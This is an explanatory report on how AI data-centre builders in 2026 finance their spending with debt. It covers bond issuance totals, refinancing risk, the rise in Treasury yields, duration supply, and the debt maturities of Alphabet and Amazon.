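# Debt-financed AI investment and the risk of refinancing it at high long-term interest rates

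## How AI borrowing is exposed to long-term interest rates

Debt-financed AI investment is the use of borrowed money to pay for the data centres, power equipment and specialised chips that run artificial intelligence systems. Until 2024 the largest technology companies paid for most of this out of their earnings. In 2026 they and the smaller firms around them are borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The yield on the 10-year US Treasury bond, the benchmark for long-term dollar borrowing, has also risen in 2026, to about 5%. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists causes that include higher energy prices, worry about government debt and possibly AI investment itself. Companies usually repay maturing debt by borrowing again, which exposes them to refinancing risk, the risk that they cannot replace the debt or can do so only at a cost they cannot afford.

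### Why the builders turned to debt

Builders pay for a data centre before it earns anything. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a campus drawing 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use, costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for new power infrastructure. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Their spending is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be the first time it is more than their combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in after running costs.

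As late as mid-May 2026, analysts expected the five companies to spend a little over $690 billion that year, almost all of their operating cash flow, according to *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026). Their borrowing had already picked up, partly because dividends and share buybacks come out of the same cash. The companies sold $20 billion of bonds in 2024 and $109 billion in 2025, about $90 billion of it in the last four months of the year. By mid-May 2026 they had sold another $152 billion.

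The five companies differ in how well their operating cash flow covers their capital spending. On the spring projections, Oracle's capital spending would be about twice its operating cash flow, and Amazon's would also exceed its own. Cash flow would exceed spending by a narrow margin at Alphabet and Meta and by a comfortable one at Microsoft. Projected spending has since risen by more than $100 billion, so those margins are now smaller unless cash flow has grown to match.

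Van Nieuwerburgh expects the spending to last. If developers finish the 183 gigawatts of American capacity he projects by 2032, investment will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025, a larger share than in the canal, railway, electrification or telecoms booms. A fall in demand for AI would lower that forecast and reduce borrowing.

### Who the borrowers are

The hyperscalers are the largest cloud and computing companies, such as the five above. They borrow mainly by selling bonds, which give bondholders a claim on everything the company earns, including income from search advertising or online retail. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips and borrow heavily to buy them. They have no older business whose income could repay their debt, so their lenders rely on customer contracts and the chips.

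Developers build data centres, lease them to a hyperscaler or a neocloud, and borrow against the rent. The legal borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own an asset and owe the debt raised against it. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that infrastructure funds, property companies and private equity investors supply the equity in these projects, while banks, private credit funds (which lend outside the public bond market) and securitisation vehicles supply the debt. Lenders accept the arrangement because a financially strong company has signed a long lease or, in some deals, given a guarantee.

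The risk can fall on investors with little connection to the data centres. The Federal Reserve found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend mostly to mid-sized firms) hold the riskier slices of this debt (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

### What a borrower pays, and when

The yield on a corporate bond is the return a buyer earns by holding it to maturity. For the company selling the bond, it is the cost of borrowing. It equals the yield on a Treasury bond of the same maturity plus a credit spread, the extra return investors want for the risk that the company fails to pay. Traders quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, its 30-year bond carried a spread of 98 basis points. At a Treasury yield of 5%, the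 same spread would mean a borrowing cost of 5.98%, and Meta cannot lower the Treasury yield by running its business better.

Treasury yields and credit spreads need not move together. Treasury yields rose markedly in the months before the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese-language summary of the report. Over the same period, spreads on investment-grade debt (BBB- or better on S&P's scale) hardly changed, and spreads on high-yield debt, which has a lower rating, widened a little. The Bank of England has also seen wider spreads for lower-rated borrowers linked to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Weaker borrowers have therefore faced both higher Treasury yields and wider spreads, while stronger borrowers have mostly faced just the higher yields.

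Most bonds carry a fixed rate. If yields rise after a company sells a bond, the company's interest payments stay the same, but the investor's bond loses value. The loss is larger the longer the bond has left to run, and investors call this sensitivity to yields "duration". Many bank loans instead carry a floating rate, which resets every few months to a short-term benchmark plus an agreed margin. The borrower's payments rise within months of an increase in short-term rates, which the central bank steers, but a rise in the 10-year yield alone does not change them.

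The timing of repayment matters as much as the rate. A borrower repays bullet debt in one sum at the end of the loan and amortising debt in instalments over its life. Suppose a company has $3.5 billion a year available for its lenders and borrows $10 billion for five years at 7%. With a bullet loan, it pays $0.7 billion a year in interest and owes the whole $10 billion in year five, far more than that year's $3.5 billion. If it repays the principal in equal instalments, its total payments fall from $2.7 billion in the first year to about $2.1 billion in the last, within the $3.5 billion available each year.

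Lenders use two ratios to judge whether a borrower can manage this:

- **Interest coverage** is profit before interest divided by the interest bill.
- **The debt service coverage ratio** is the cash available in a period divided by the interest and principal due in it.

On the amortising loan, the debt service coverage ratio starts at 1.3 and rises to about 1.6, so the company can repay the debt from its own cash. On the bullet loan, the ratio is 5.0 for four years and 0.33 in the fifth. Interest coverage would not reveal this shortfall, because the interest is the same in year five as in year one. The company could have saved its surplus from the earlier years, but if it is still expanding, it will probably have spent the money on more chips and will need a new lender. Analysts therefore look first at a borrower's maturity profile, the schedule showing how much of its debt falls due each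 year.

### Replacing old debt and raising new debt

A company that sells a bond may be replacing an old one or adding to its debt. The sale looks the same either way, but higher yields affect the two cases very differently.

Suppose a firm owes $100 billion at fixed rates, with 5% of it maturing this year, and wants to borrow $60 billion more for construction. Market yields then rise by two percentage points. The firm still pays the old rate on $95 billion. Refinancing the maturing $5 billion at the higher rate adds $0.1 billion a year to its interest bill. The same rise adds $1.2 billion a year to the interest on the $60 billion of new debt, twelve times as much.

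Suppose the old debt costs 4%, the market rate has risen from 4% to 6%, and the firm earns $30 billion a year before interest.

| What the firm does | Annual interest | Interest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Position before the rise | $4.0bn | 7.5 |
| Replaces $5bn at 6%, borrows nothing new | $4.1bn | 7.3 |
| Replaces $5bn and borrows $60bn, all at 4% | $6.4bn | 4.7 |
| Replaces $5bn and borrows $60bn, all at 6% | $7.7bn | 3.9 |

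Most of the fall in the coverage ratio comes from borrowing $60 billion, which would have cut it to 4.7 even if rates had not risen. The rise in rates lowers it further, to 3.9. The ratio barely changes for the firm that only replaces its maturing debt.

If 6% is too expensive, the firm can build less, but it must repay the $5 billion or default. Refinancing risk in the strict sense therefore applies to that smaller sum, while a high rate is mainly a reason to postpone new projects. A half-finished data centre lies somewhere between the two cases, since a developer who runs out of money midway owns a site that earns no rent.

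The firm in the example faces little refinancing risk because only a small share of its debt matures each year. If yields stay high and another 5% of the old debt matures each year, the extra interest cost rises slowly, to $0.5 billion a year after five years. If the whole $100 billion had fallen due at once, the extra cost would be $2 billion a year, and the firm would have to find lenders for $100 billion in a single year. In the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, officials warned that higher debt-service costs could amplify existing weaknesses at businesses with high leverage and upcoming refinancing needs. Hyperscalers face less of this risk for now. Eufinger and Sakasai found that most hyperscaler bonds sold since 2025 run for five years or longer, so few will need replacing before 2030. But what the companies borrow today will add to the debt that matures in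 the 2030s.

### How much AI debt there is

Published totals for AI borrowing run from about $300 billion to more than $1 trillion. They measure different things.

The Bank of England's forecast is the narrowest. The Bank expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) says the Bank counts the usual five hyperscalers and SpaceX. Its figure is close to the total of about $300 billion that Eufinger and Sakasai expected from the five alone. Neither figure includes chip makers or data-centre operators.

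The Federal Reserve counts debt tied to "advanced computing", regardless of the borrower, and found more than $680 billion issued by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the count includes public offerings and Rule 144A securities, which companies sell privately to large institutions that can then trade them with one another. It excludes Section 4(a)(2) placements, which a company negotiates directly with a small group of lenders. Much private credit takes the form of these placements, so total borrowing is probably higher.

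Other estimates fall in between. In June, Morgan Stanley forecast over $570 billion of AI debt issuance worldwide for the year, according to San Diego Sun's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. The EconoTimes headline gives a market estimate of $599 billion, and the article cites an estimate of about $368 billion for investment-grade AI bonds alone.

| Amount | What it measures | Who and what it covers |
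|---|---|---|
| Over $305bn | Issuance, forecast for all of 2026 | Hyperscalers' bonds (Bank of England, in Morningstar) |
| About $368bn | Issuance, 2026 | Investment-grade AI-related bonds (EconoTimes) |
| Over $570bn | Issuance, forecast for all of 2026 | AI-related debt worldwide (Morgan Stanley, in San Diego Sun) |
| Over $680bn | Issuance, 2026 to October | Advanced-computing debt, public and Rule 144A (Federal Reserve, in EconoTimes) |
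| Over $1.1tn | Debt outstanding, October 2026 | Public debt tied to advanced computing (Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg) |

The hyperscalers' own bonds for the whole year come to a little under half of the borrowing the Fed counted in ten months. The comparison is rough because the two central banks differ in what they count, but it suggests that much of the borrowing comes from chip makers, developers, neoclouds and special-purpose vehicles. Some of the difference will also be hyperscaler borrowing in forms other than bonds.

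The $1.1 trillion is debt outstanding, while the $680 billion is a year's borrowing. If both covered the same securities, about three-fifths of the debt outstanding would be less than a year old. Borrowers would then already be paying 2026 yields on most of it, and if those rates were fixed, a further rise would cost them nothing until the debt matured. Two extra percentage points on the whole $680 billion would come to $13.6 billion a year, less than 2% of what the five largest builders expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. That is bearable in aggregate, so any refinancing trouble will come from how the debt is spread among borrowers and across years.

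The Fed tracks all the balance-sheet debt of seven companies (the five largest hyperscalers, Broadcom and Nvidia), whatever the money paid for. Fed Governor Michael Barr said in November that this debt "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end". EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had passed that mark by the middle of the year, but Barr's statement is the more authoritative source. None of these totals includes lease commitments and guarantees, which bring the Bank of England's figure for the hyperscalers' obligations to more than $4 trillion.

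### Why AI's share is 31% on one measure and 8% on the other

The Fed puts advanced computing at about 31% of investment-grade debt issuance in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' share at about 8%. Some of the gap arises because the Bank counts only hyperscalers, but most of it arises because the two institutions divide by different totals.

The Bank divides by worldwide investment-grade issuance. If $305 billion is 8% of that, the total is about $3.8 trillion, which is plausible given that the OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* counts $6.8 trillion of corporate bonds of all ratings issued globally in 2025. The Fed's denominator is much smaller because it leaves out banks and other financial companies, which sell a large share of all investment-grade bonds. If the Fed's numerator is close to the $368 billion estimate, its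 denominator is about $1.2 trillion, less than a third of the Bank's. On these figures, the wider numerator makes the Fed's share about 1.2 times the Bank's, and the smaller denominator multiplies that by about 3.2, which gives the ratio of 31 to 8. This split is approximate because the shares are rounded and the $368 billion is not the Fed's own number.

The larger share is more useful for judging refinancing risk because issuers will be asking many of the same investors to buy again when today's bonds mature. American insurers and pension funds that buy dollar bonds usually cap how much they hold in any one company or industry, and AI makes up far more of their market than of the world market. Eufinger and Sakasai cite an estimate close to the Fed's, about 30% of net new investment-grade supply in dollars, and put AI-related debt at about 15% of the whole US investment-grade market.

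## The rise in Treasury yields in 2026 and what AI borrowing contributed

The 10-year Treasury yield was 3.97% on 27 February 2026, the last business day before the war with Iran began, according to Treasury data in YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate*. By early October it was close to 5.3%. A company that sold a 10-year bond in October therefore paid about 1.3 percentage points more than it would have in February, not counting any change in its credit spread. AI borrowing grew quickly over the same months, and analysts disagree about how much of the rise in yields it caused.

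### The path of yields from February to December

Treasury yields first jumped in the spring. The government sold 10-year notes at a yield of 4.468% on 12 May (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Auction Results*, 2026), and a sell-off that month took the 30-year yield to its highest level since 2007 (Reuters, *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*, 2026). Yields had fallen a little by early June, then climbed again. On 17 August the 30-year yield was 5.31% in the official daily series (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026), above its May peak and the highest since June 2007 (Leask and Conlon, *30-year Treasury yield tops 5.31%, the highest in 19 years*, 2026).

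The Federal Reserve kept its policy rate at 3.50% to 3.75% in July, though three of the twelve voters wanted to raise it. In September it raised the rate for the first time since 2023. The 10-year yield broke above 5% in late summer and kept climbing. It traded at 5.35% during the day on 7 October (Conlon and Bhaimiya, *10-year Treasury note yield hits highest level since 2002*, 2026). The official series, which records one yield a day, peaked at 5.29% (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb*, 2026).

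The 10-year Treasury yield then fell to 4.84% in early November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Slips to 4.84% Even as Fed Hike Bets Rise* (2026). By 1 December it was back at about 5%. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) put it at 4.979% early that day, and Once's *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (2026) reported it above 5% a few hours later. Traders had fully priced in another quarter-point Fed rate rise on 9 December.

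### Expected rates, inflation and the term premium

Analysts divide a Treasury yield in two ways. One splits it into the real yield and inflation compensation. The real yield is the return after inflation, which is the yield on an inflation-indexed Treasury. Inflation compensation is the extra yield on an ordinary Treasury. The other splits it into the average short-term rate that investors expect over the bond's life and the term premium, which is the extra yield they want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones.

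The 10-year Treasury yield rose by 0.64 percentage points between 4 December 2025 and 31 July 2026, and higher real yields account for 0.62 points of that. The Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2025) lists a 10-year yield of 4.11% and a 10-year real yield of 1.85% for the December date, which leaves 2.26% for inflation compensation. On the July date the same series stood at 4.75% and 2.47%, which leaves 2.28%. The minutes of the Federal Reserve's July meeting describe the same pattern over a shorter period, in which Treasury yields rose by 0.25 to 0.30 points, nearly all of it because of higher real rates.

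The rise in real yields is weak evidence for an AI effect, because an investment boom and a central bank fighting an oil shock both produce this pattern. Jonathan Hill, who runs US inflation strategy at Barclays, told Reuters that it fits an investment boom, in which AI companies' demand for capital raises real yields now while investors expect productivity gains to hold inflation down later. In the case of an oil shock, if investors trust the Fed to bring inflation back to 2%, they ask for no extra inflation compensation over ten years, and the higher policy rates they expect raise real yields. The July minutes give this second explanation some support. Near-term inflation compensation fell after the Fed's June meeting, and investors told the Fed's staff that the Committee's resolve on prices was part of the reason.

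The term premium gives a more direct measure, because issuing more long-term bonds should raise it. In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, a note for the bond manager PIMCO, Karoui used a standard model to break down the 0.51-point rise in the 10-year yield between 27 February and 27 May. Expected short-term rates accounted for 0.38 points and the term premium for 0.13. Estimates from such models differ, and this one covers only the first part of the year's rise.

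Yields at different maturities allow a rough check on the later months.

| Date | 2-year yield | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | 3.52% | 4.11% | 4.76% |
| 17 August 2026 | 4.18% | 4.72% | 5.31% |
| 7 October 2026 (during the day) | 4.82% | 5.35% | 5.72% |
| Rise to 7 October, in points | 1.30 | 1.24 | 0.96 |

A glut of long bonds should raise long yields more than short ones. Over these ten months the 2-year yield rose most, which suggests that expected policy rates were the main cause. The 30-year yield still rose about three-quarters as much as the 2-year, which is a lot for a bond that matures long after any one round of Fed increases ends. Investors must have come to expect higher rates for many years, demand a larger term premium, or both.

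### War, deficits and competing bonds

Before the war, investors expected central banks to hold or cut their policy rates by the end of 2026, according to the May *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* (2026) from the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a panel of bankers and investors that advises on government debt. By May, oil prices had risen nearly 60% since the fighting began. Higher energy prices add to inflation, and investors came to expect rate increases instead.

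Oil prices explain the spring rise in Treasury yields better than the August rise. According to the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's August letter, Brent crude fell from a spring peak near $126 a barrel to the low $70s in June, then rose again in July but stayed well below the peak. Yet the 30-year yield passed its May high in August. By October, oil and yields were rising together again, with US crude up 20% since the end of July and the 10-year yield up 0.6 points.

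Yields rose in other countries too. On 7 October the 10-year yield was 5.447% in Britain and 4.876% in France. National Mortgage News' *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest in decades* (2026) attributed the worldwide sell-off to fear that geopolitical turmoil would bring more supply shocks and inflation. The Bank of England explained the rise in UK yields mainly by higher expected policy rates, and said fiscal and political uncertainty played a larger part in France. American hyperscalers sell bonds in sterling and euros, but too few to drive those markets.

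Government borrowing explains the high starting level of US yields better than their rise in 2026. In the first nine months of the fiscal year, the government spent $5,518 billion and took in $4,151 billion, according to U.S. Treasury's *Highlights of Treasury's August 2026 Quarterly Refunding Presentation* (2026). The $1,367 billion deficit was 5.6% of GDP, slightly less than a year earlier, and the dealers who bid at Treasury auctions expected auction sizes to stay the same. Investors were also worried about future rates before the war. Covitz and Engstrom (2026) found in *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much* that the interest rate implied for a one-year loan nine years ahead had risen more in five years than at any time since the late 1970s and early 1980s.

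Corporate bonds also competed with Treasuries for investors' money. In January, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that companies could sell as much as $2.25 trillion of investment-grade bonds in 2026, according to GlobeSt's *Corporate bond boom puts pressure on Treasuries and could push rates higher* (2026). An investor who would otherwise buy a Treasury bond "might decide to buy Microsoft", Mark Malek of Siebert Financial said in The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). If enough investors do so, the Treasury has to offer a higher yield to sell its debt.

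The Treasury had to pay a higher yield to attract buyers for its 10-year notes in September, even though demand was above average. The yield was 4.834%, up from 4.683% in August. Investors bid $2.71 for every dollar on offer, compared with an average of $2.49 at the previous ten sales, according to finanzen.at's *Ten-Year Note Auction Attracts Well Above Average Demand*.

### How AI borrowing adds to duration supply

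A company that sells a long bond competes for investors' money and also asks them to take on interest-rate risk. A bond's duration measures this risk and is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when yields rise by one percentage point. Insurers, pension funds and bond funds limit how much of this risk they hold, so when borrowers offer more, long-bond prices have to fall until someone takes it. Duration supply is the total interest-rate risk that borrowers pass to investors in a given period.

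To add up bonds of different maturities, analysts convert each into 10-year equivalents, the amount of 10-year bonds that would lose the same value from the same rise in yields. They multiply the amount sold by the bond's duration and divide by the duration of a 10-year bond. The conversion for $10 billion of bonds sold at a 5% yield is as follows.

| Bond | Duration | Approximate loss if yields rise one point | 10-year equivalents |
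|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year | 4.4 | $0.44bn | $5.6bn |
| 10-year | 7.8 | $0.78bn | $10bn |
| 30-year | 15.5 | $1.55bn | $19.8bn |

Hyperscalers have favoured long maturities. Karoui calculated that by late May they had sold about $21 billion of 10-year dollar bonds and $32 billion of 30-year ones, or 13% of all investment-grade supply at 10 years and more than 30% at 30 years. Using the conversion above, those two maturities alone came to about $85 billion of 10-year equivalents.

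Floating-rate loans carry almost no duration, but they can still add to duration supply if the borrower uses an interest-rate swap to exchange its floating payments for fixed ones. In *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a February 2026 analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls expect data-centre owners to do this often. The owners want fixed rates to match their long-lived buildings, while private lenders prefer to lend at floating rates.

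Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion at a floating benchmark rate, currently 4%, plus 2.5 points. It also signs a ten-year swap with a bank, agreeing to pay 4.5% fixed and receive the benchmark. The benchmark it receives cancels the benchmark it owes on the loan, so it pays 7% in total. If the benchmark rises to 6%, the loan costs 8.5%, but the bank pays the developer a net 1.5 points, so the total is still 7%.

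The bank has agreed to receive a fixed rate for ten years, so it loses money when yields rise, much as the owner of a 10-year bond would. Swap dealers rarely keep this risk. They sell Treasuries to offset it or find an investor to receive the fixed rate instead. Either way, investors have to absorb about $1 billion of 10-year equivalents, even though the developer hasn't sold a bond.

The swap protects the developer from a rise in the benchmark rate while it runs. It does not lock in the 2.5-point margin for a future loan or oblige anyone to lend. If the loan matures after five years, the developer still has to find a new lender halfway through the swap.

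AI borrowing can add duration to the market even when the total amount of corporate bonds stays the same. Banks and other financial firms, which sold about 38% of investment-grade bonds in 2025, mostly want floating-rate debt. They sell fixed-rate bonds and then enter swaps, receiving fixed and paying floating, which takes duration back out of the market. If a hyperscaler's bond replaces a bank's, investors buy the same amount of bonds, but without the bank's swap more duration stays in the market.

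### The Dallas Fed's estimate

De Vere and colleagues estimated that the roughly $300 billion of investment-grade AI bonds Wall Street forecast for 2026 would amount to as much as $360 billion of 10-year equivalents if issued at the long maturities AI companies had recently used. That is about an eighth of the duration supplied by Treasury issuance, so the implied Treasury total is roughly $2.9 trillion. Market participants told the economists that swaps, which the estimate excludes, may have added $50 billion or more in the last quarter of 2025.

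Companies have since borrowed more than the forecasts assumed. EconoTimes cited a market estimate of about $368 billion in investment-grade AI bonds, which comes to about $440 billion under the same conversion, or 15% of Treasury supply. Ramaswamy also gave Reuters a share of about 15% in June. Swaps of $50 billion every quarter would add about 7 percentage points. The Fed's wider count of more than $680 billion of advanced-computing debt by October would put the share above a quarter, but that is an overstatement because the count includes high-yield debt, which usually matures sooner.

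These are gross figures, and other companies have been selling fewer long bonds. Excluding the hyperscalers, 30-year bonds made up less than 10% of investment-grade supply by late May, which Karoui calculates is the lowest share since the pandemic. Some of the hyperscalers' long bonds have therefore replaced long bonds that other companies would have sold.

De Vere and colleagues also looked for traces of the swaps in market prices. A larger supply of Treasuries and more companies paying fixed rates in swaps should both raise 30-year yields relative to 10-year yields. But a larger supply of Treasuries should also raise Treasury yields relative to swap rates, while more companies paying fixed should do the opposite. The economists measured how closely each gap followed three common estimates of the 10-year term premium.

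The gap between 30-year and 10-year yields had become more sensitive to the term premium on all three. The gap between the 30-year Treasury yield and swap rates had become less sensitive on two and slightly more sensitive on the third. Swap-driven supply would produce roughly this pattern, which suggests that the supply reached the market, but the economists gave no figure for how much it raised yields.

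### The case against a large AI effect

MSCI, the investment-index company, accepts in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) that very safe corporate bonds compete with Treasuries. The competition is strongest when the spread between their yields is tiny, because investors then treat the two as nearly the same asset. But since the autumn of 2025, spreads on many hyperscaler bonds have risen towards ordinary investment-grade levels. Investors who want the safety of Treasuries are less likely to accept these bonds instead, so new ones should draw less money out of the Treasury market.

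MSCI also expects limits on how fast the borrowing can grow. Wider spreads make new bonds more expensive to issue. Banks that arrange the deals have internal caps on their exposure to each company, and they stay within them by buying credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default. The price of these swaps has risen even more than the bonds' spreads.

MSCI's argument is stronger for investors who want safety than for those who want long duration. A pension fund that wants long fixed payments can get them from an Amazon bond or a Treasury bond, despite the difference in credit risk. MSCI itself notes that funds tracking a broad bond index hold both kinds, and that the volume of borrowing could still raise all yields. Even if MSCI is right, an AI company with debt to replace benefits little. If investors charge for the extra supply through wider spreads instead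 of higher Treasury yields, other borrowers avoid the cost but the AI company still pays it.

Karoui of PIMCO argues that changing expectations of Fed policy caused most of the spring's rise in yields, and that AI debt will push yields up slowly over several years. In late May, the average duration of the main US bond indices was still well below its post-pandemic peak, so investors had not yet had to absorb an unusual amount of interest-rate risk. Yields on hyperscalers' longest bonds had risen relative to those on their 10-year bonds, so investors were demanding more at the maturities where those companies sold the most debt.

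Karoui's data end in May, and the 10-year yield rose by another 0.8 percentage points before its October peak. Karoui's split also attributes none of the rise in expected policy rates to AI. Most of the Fed's policymakers said in June that strong AI investment was helping the economy grow faster than it could sustain, which might make inflation more persistent, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC minutes participants generally saw upside risks to price stability as elevated* (2026). If the Fed raises rates partly for that reason, some of the 0.38 points that Karoui assigned to rate expectations is due to AI investment, whether or not companies borrow to fund it.

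The Bank of England took a middle position in November, saying that AI investment increases the demand for capital, which "may be contributing" to higher real interest rates worldwide. The evidence supports that caution. AI borrowing was large enough to affect yields and came at a bad time for long bonds, but the war and the Fed's response explain more of the rise, and no one has yet cleanly separated AI's share from theirs.

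### Whether AI borrowing raises its own refinancing cost

If AI companies push up Treasury yields, they raise the rate at which they and their weaker competitors will later refinance their debt. The term premium gives a rough upper limit on this effect. It accounted for about a quarter of the rise that Karoui measured, and a quarter of the whole rise to October would be about 0.34 percentage points. Government borrowing and uncertainty about inflation must explain part of that, so 0.34 points is a generous estimate of how much AI companies' long-term debt has raised yields since February. The estimate excludes any increase in expected policy rates caused by AI investment.

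On the $680 billion that the Fed counted, an extra 0.34 percentage points of interest costs $2.3 billion a year, less than 0.3% of the five largest builders' capital spending. If the companies borrowed that $2.3 billion too, yields would rise by only about another 0.001 percentage points, too little to start a cycle of rising yields and borrowing.

The effect on yields could grow as AI borrowing does. Goldman Sachs expects technology companies to borrow $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to The Straits Times. If the ceiling rises in proportion, it would reach about 0.6 percentage points, which would add $60 million a year in interest on a $10 billion loan. That would hardly affect a hyperscaler, but it might matter to a neocloud that already spends most of its cash on interest and principal.

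Part of this cost falls on companies that did not cause it. When Amazon sells 30-year bonds and Treasury yields rise, a developer replacing a construction loan with long-term debt that month pays the higher rate too.

The loop would also run in reverse if AI spending fell. Hyperscalers would sell fewer bonds, the Fed would have less reason to raise rates, and Treasury yields would probably fall. But lenders would also see more risk in companies whose income depends on AI and charge the weaker ones wider spreads, so lower Treasury yields would do little for the companies that most needed cheaper debt.

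### Whether yields will stay high

Several forces that raised yields in 2026 look likely to last. The war continues to disrupt energy supplies, and the Fed is still raising rates. In May, the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee saw a possible case for larger sales of notes and bonds in fiscal 2027. Microsoft had not yet sold long-term bonds to fund its 2026 and 2027 spending when TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* compared the hyperscalers, so it may still become another large seller. Chris Della Fave of Post Oak Group, which advises companies on raising money, told The Straits Times that AI debt would keep yields from falling much even if the war and the oil market settled.

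The case for lower yields rests partly on the autumn, when the 10-year yield lost almost half a point between early October and early November while traders were raising their bets on another Fed increase. Buyers were pushing it down again on 30 November as the Fed prepared to act (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*). Long yields can fall when the Fed raises short rates if investors think the increases will slow the economy and lead to cuts later. Oil prices dropped quickly in June once a ceasefire held, and another lasting truce would remove much of the reason for tightening. Yields near 5% also attract insurers and pension funds, which helps explain the strong September auction.

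Market prices on 1 December implied no large fall in Treasury yields. With the 2-year yield at 4.77% and the 10-year at 4.98%, an investor buying the 10-year bond would do better than one buying the 2-year only if eight-year Treasury yields were below about 5.0% in late 2028. That break-even rate includes a term premium, so investors may expect a lower rate. It is still a reasonable planning figure for a company with debt due in 2028, because the company could not have locked in a much lower Treasury rate for that date.

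## Alphabet and Amazon: long-dated bonds from highly rated companies

Alphabet and Amazon have little debt to refinance before 2030, although both have borrowed on a larger scale than ever before. Moody's rates Alphabet Aa2, two steps below its top grade, and S&P rates it AA+, one step below, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). High yields still matter to both companies, mainly because they expect to keep borrowing.

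### What the two companies sold

Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion at the end of 2024 to $46.5 billion a year later, according to *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing* (Gerut, 2026). It sold another $45 billion of dollar notes and $35.8 billion of foreign-currency notes in the first nine months of 2026, according to a company filing cited in *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (EconoTimes, 2026). In November it sold €6 billion and C$6 billion of bonds, along with its first in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. If the two Asian sales raised the minimum amounts the company was considering, its bond sales for the year total about $94 billion.

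In its second-quarter filing, Alphabet (2026) reported the average terms of the notes it sold in the first half of the year. A bond's coupon is its fixed yearly interest rate.

| Currency | Amount | Average coupon | Average maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | $20.0bn | 4.80% | 15 years |
| Sterling | £5.5bn | 5.31% | 31 years |
| Swiss franc | CHF3.1bn | 1.06% | 10 years |
| Euro | €9.0bn | 3.90% | 13 years |
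| Canadian dollar | C$8.5bn | 4.35% | 15 years |
| Yen | ¥576.5bn | 2.65% | 8 years |

At June exchange rates, the average coupon across all six currencies was about 4.2%. The low franc and yen coupons make that figure look better than it is, because Alphabet must repay in those currencies, and the debt would cost more in dollars if either rose. The main attraction of foreign markets is a different set of buyers. An American fund that owns as much Alphabet debt as its rules allow can't buy more, but a Swiss insurer may own none.

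Amazon sold $15 billion of notes in November 2025. Its 2026 total is about $99 billion, with $63 billion in dollars and $36 billion in other currencies, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, whose portfolios may hold these companies' bonds. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of long-term borrowing in the first quarter, more than half of the 2026 total. In June it sold C$14 billion of bonds, breaking the record for a Canadian dollar sale that Alphabet had set in May (Stanciuc, *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*, 2026).

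Alphabet's sterling sale in February included a bond due in 2126. Gerut notes that no technology company had sold a 100-year bond in decades. The coupons in that sale run up to 6.13%, and at that rate £100 repaid in a century is worth about 26 pence today. Nearly all of the bond's value comes from the interest payments, so for Alphabet it works much like a loan that never falls due. Life insurers and corporate pension funds are the usual buyers of very long bonds because they owe payments decades ahead.

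### When the money falls due

Alphabet had $101.1 billion of long-term debt at the end of June. Its filing gives a range of maturities for each group of notes, not a total for each year, so the share due before 2030 has to be estimated.

Alphabet must repay some of its debt before 2030. Notes from 2016 worth $2 billion mature in 2026, and $0.5 billion of floating-rate notes mature in 2028. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) lists $2.5 billion of February's dollar notes as due in 2029. Swiss franc notes worth CHF905 million, or about $1.1 billion, are due the same year (Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances*, 2026). If the $1.7 billion that Alphabet lists as other long-term debt also falls due before 2030, the total is $7.8 billion. None of the 2026 euro and Canadian dollar notes mature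 before 2030.

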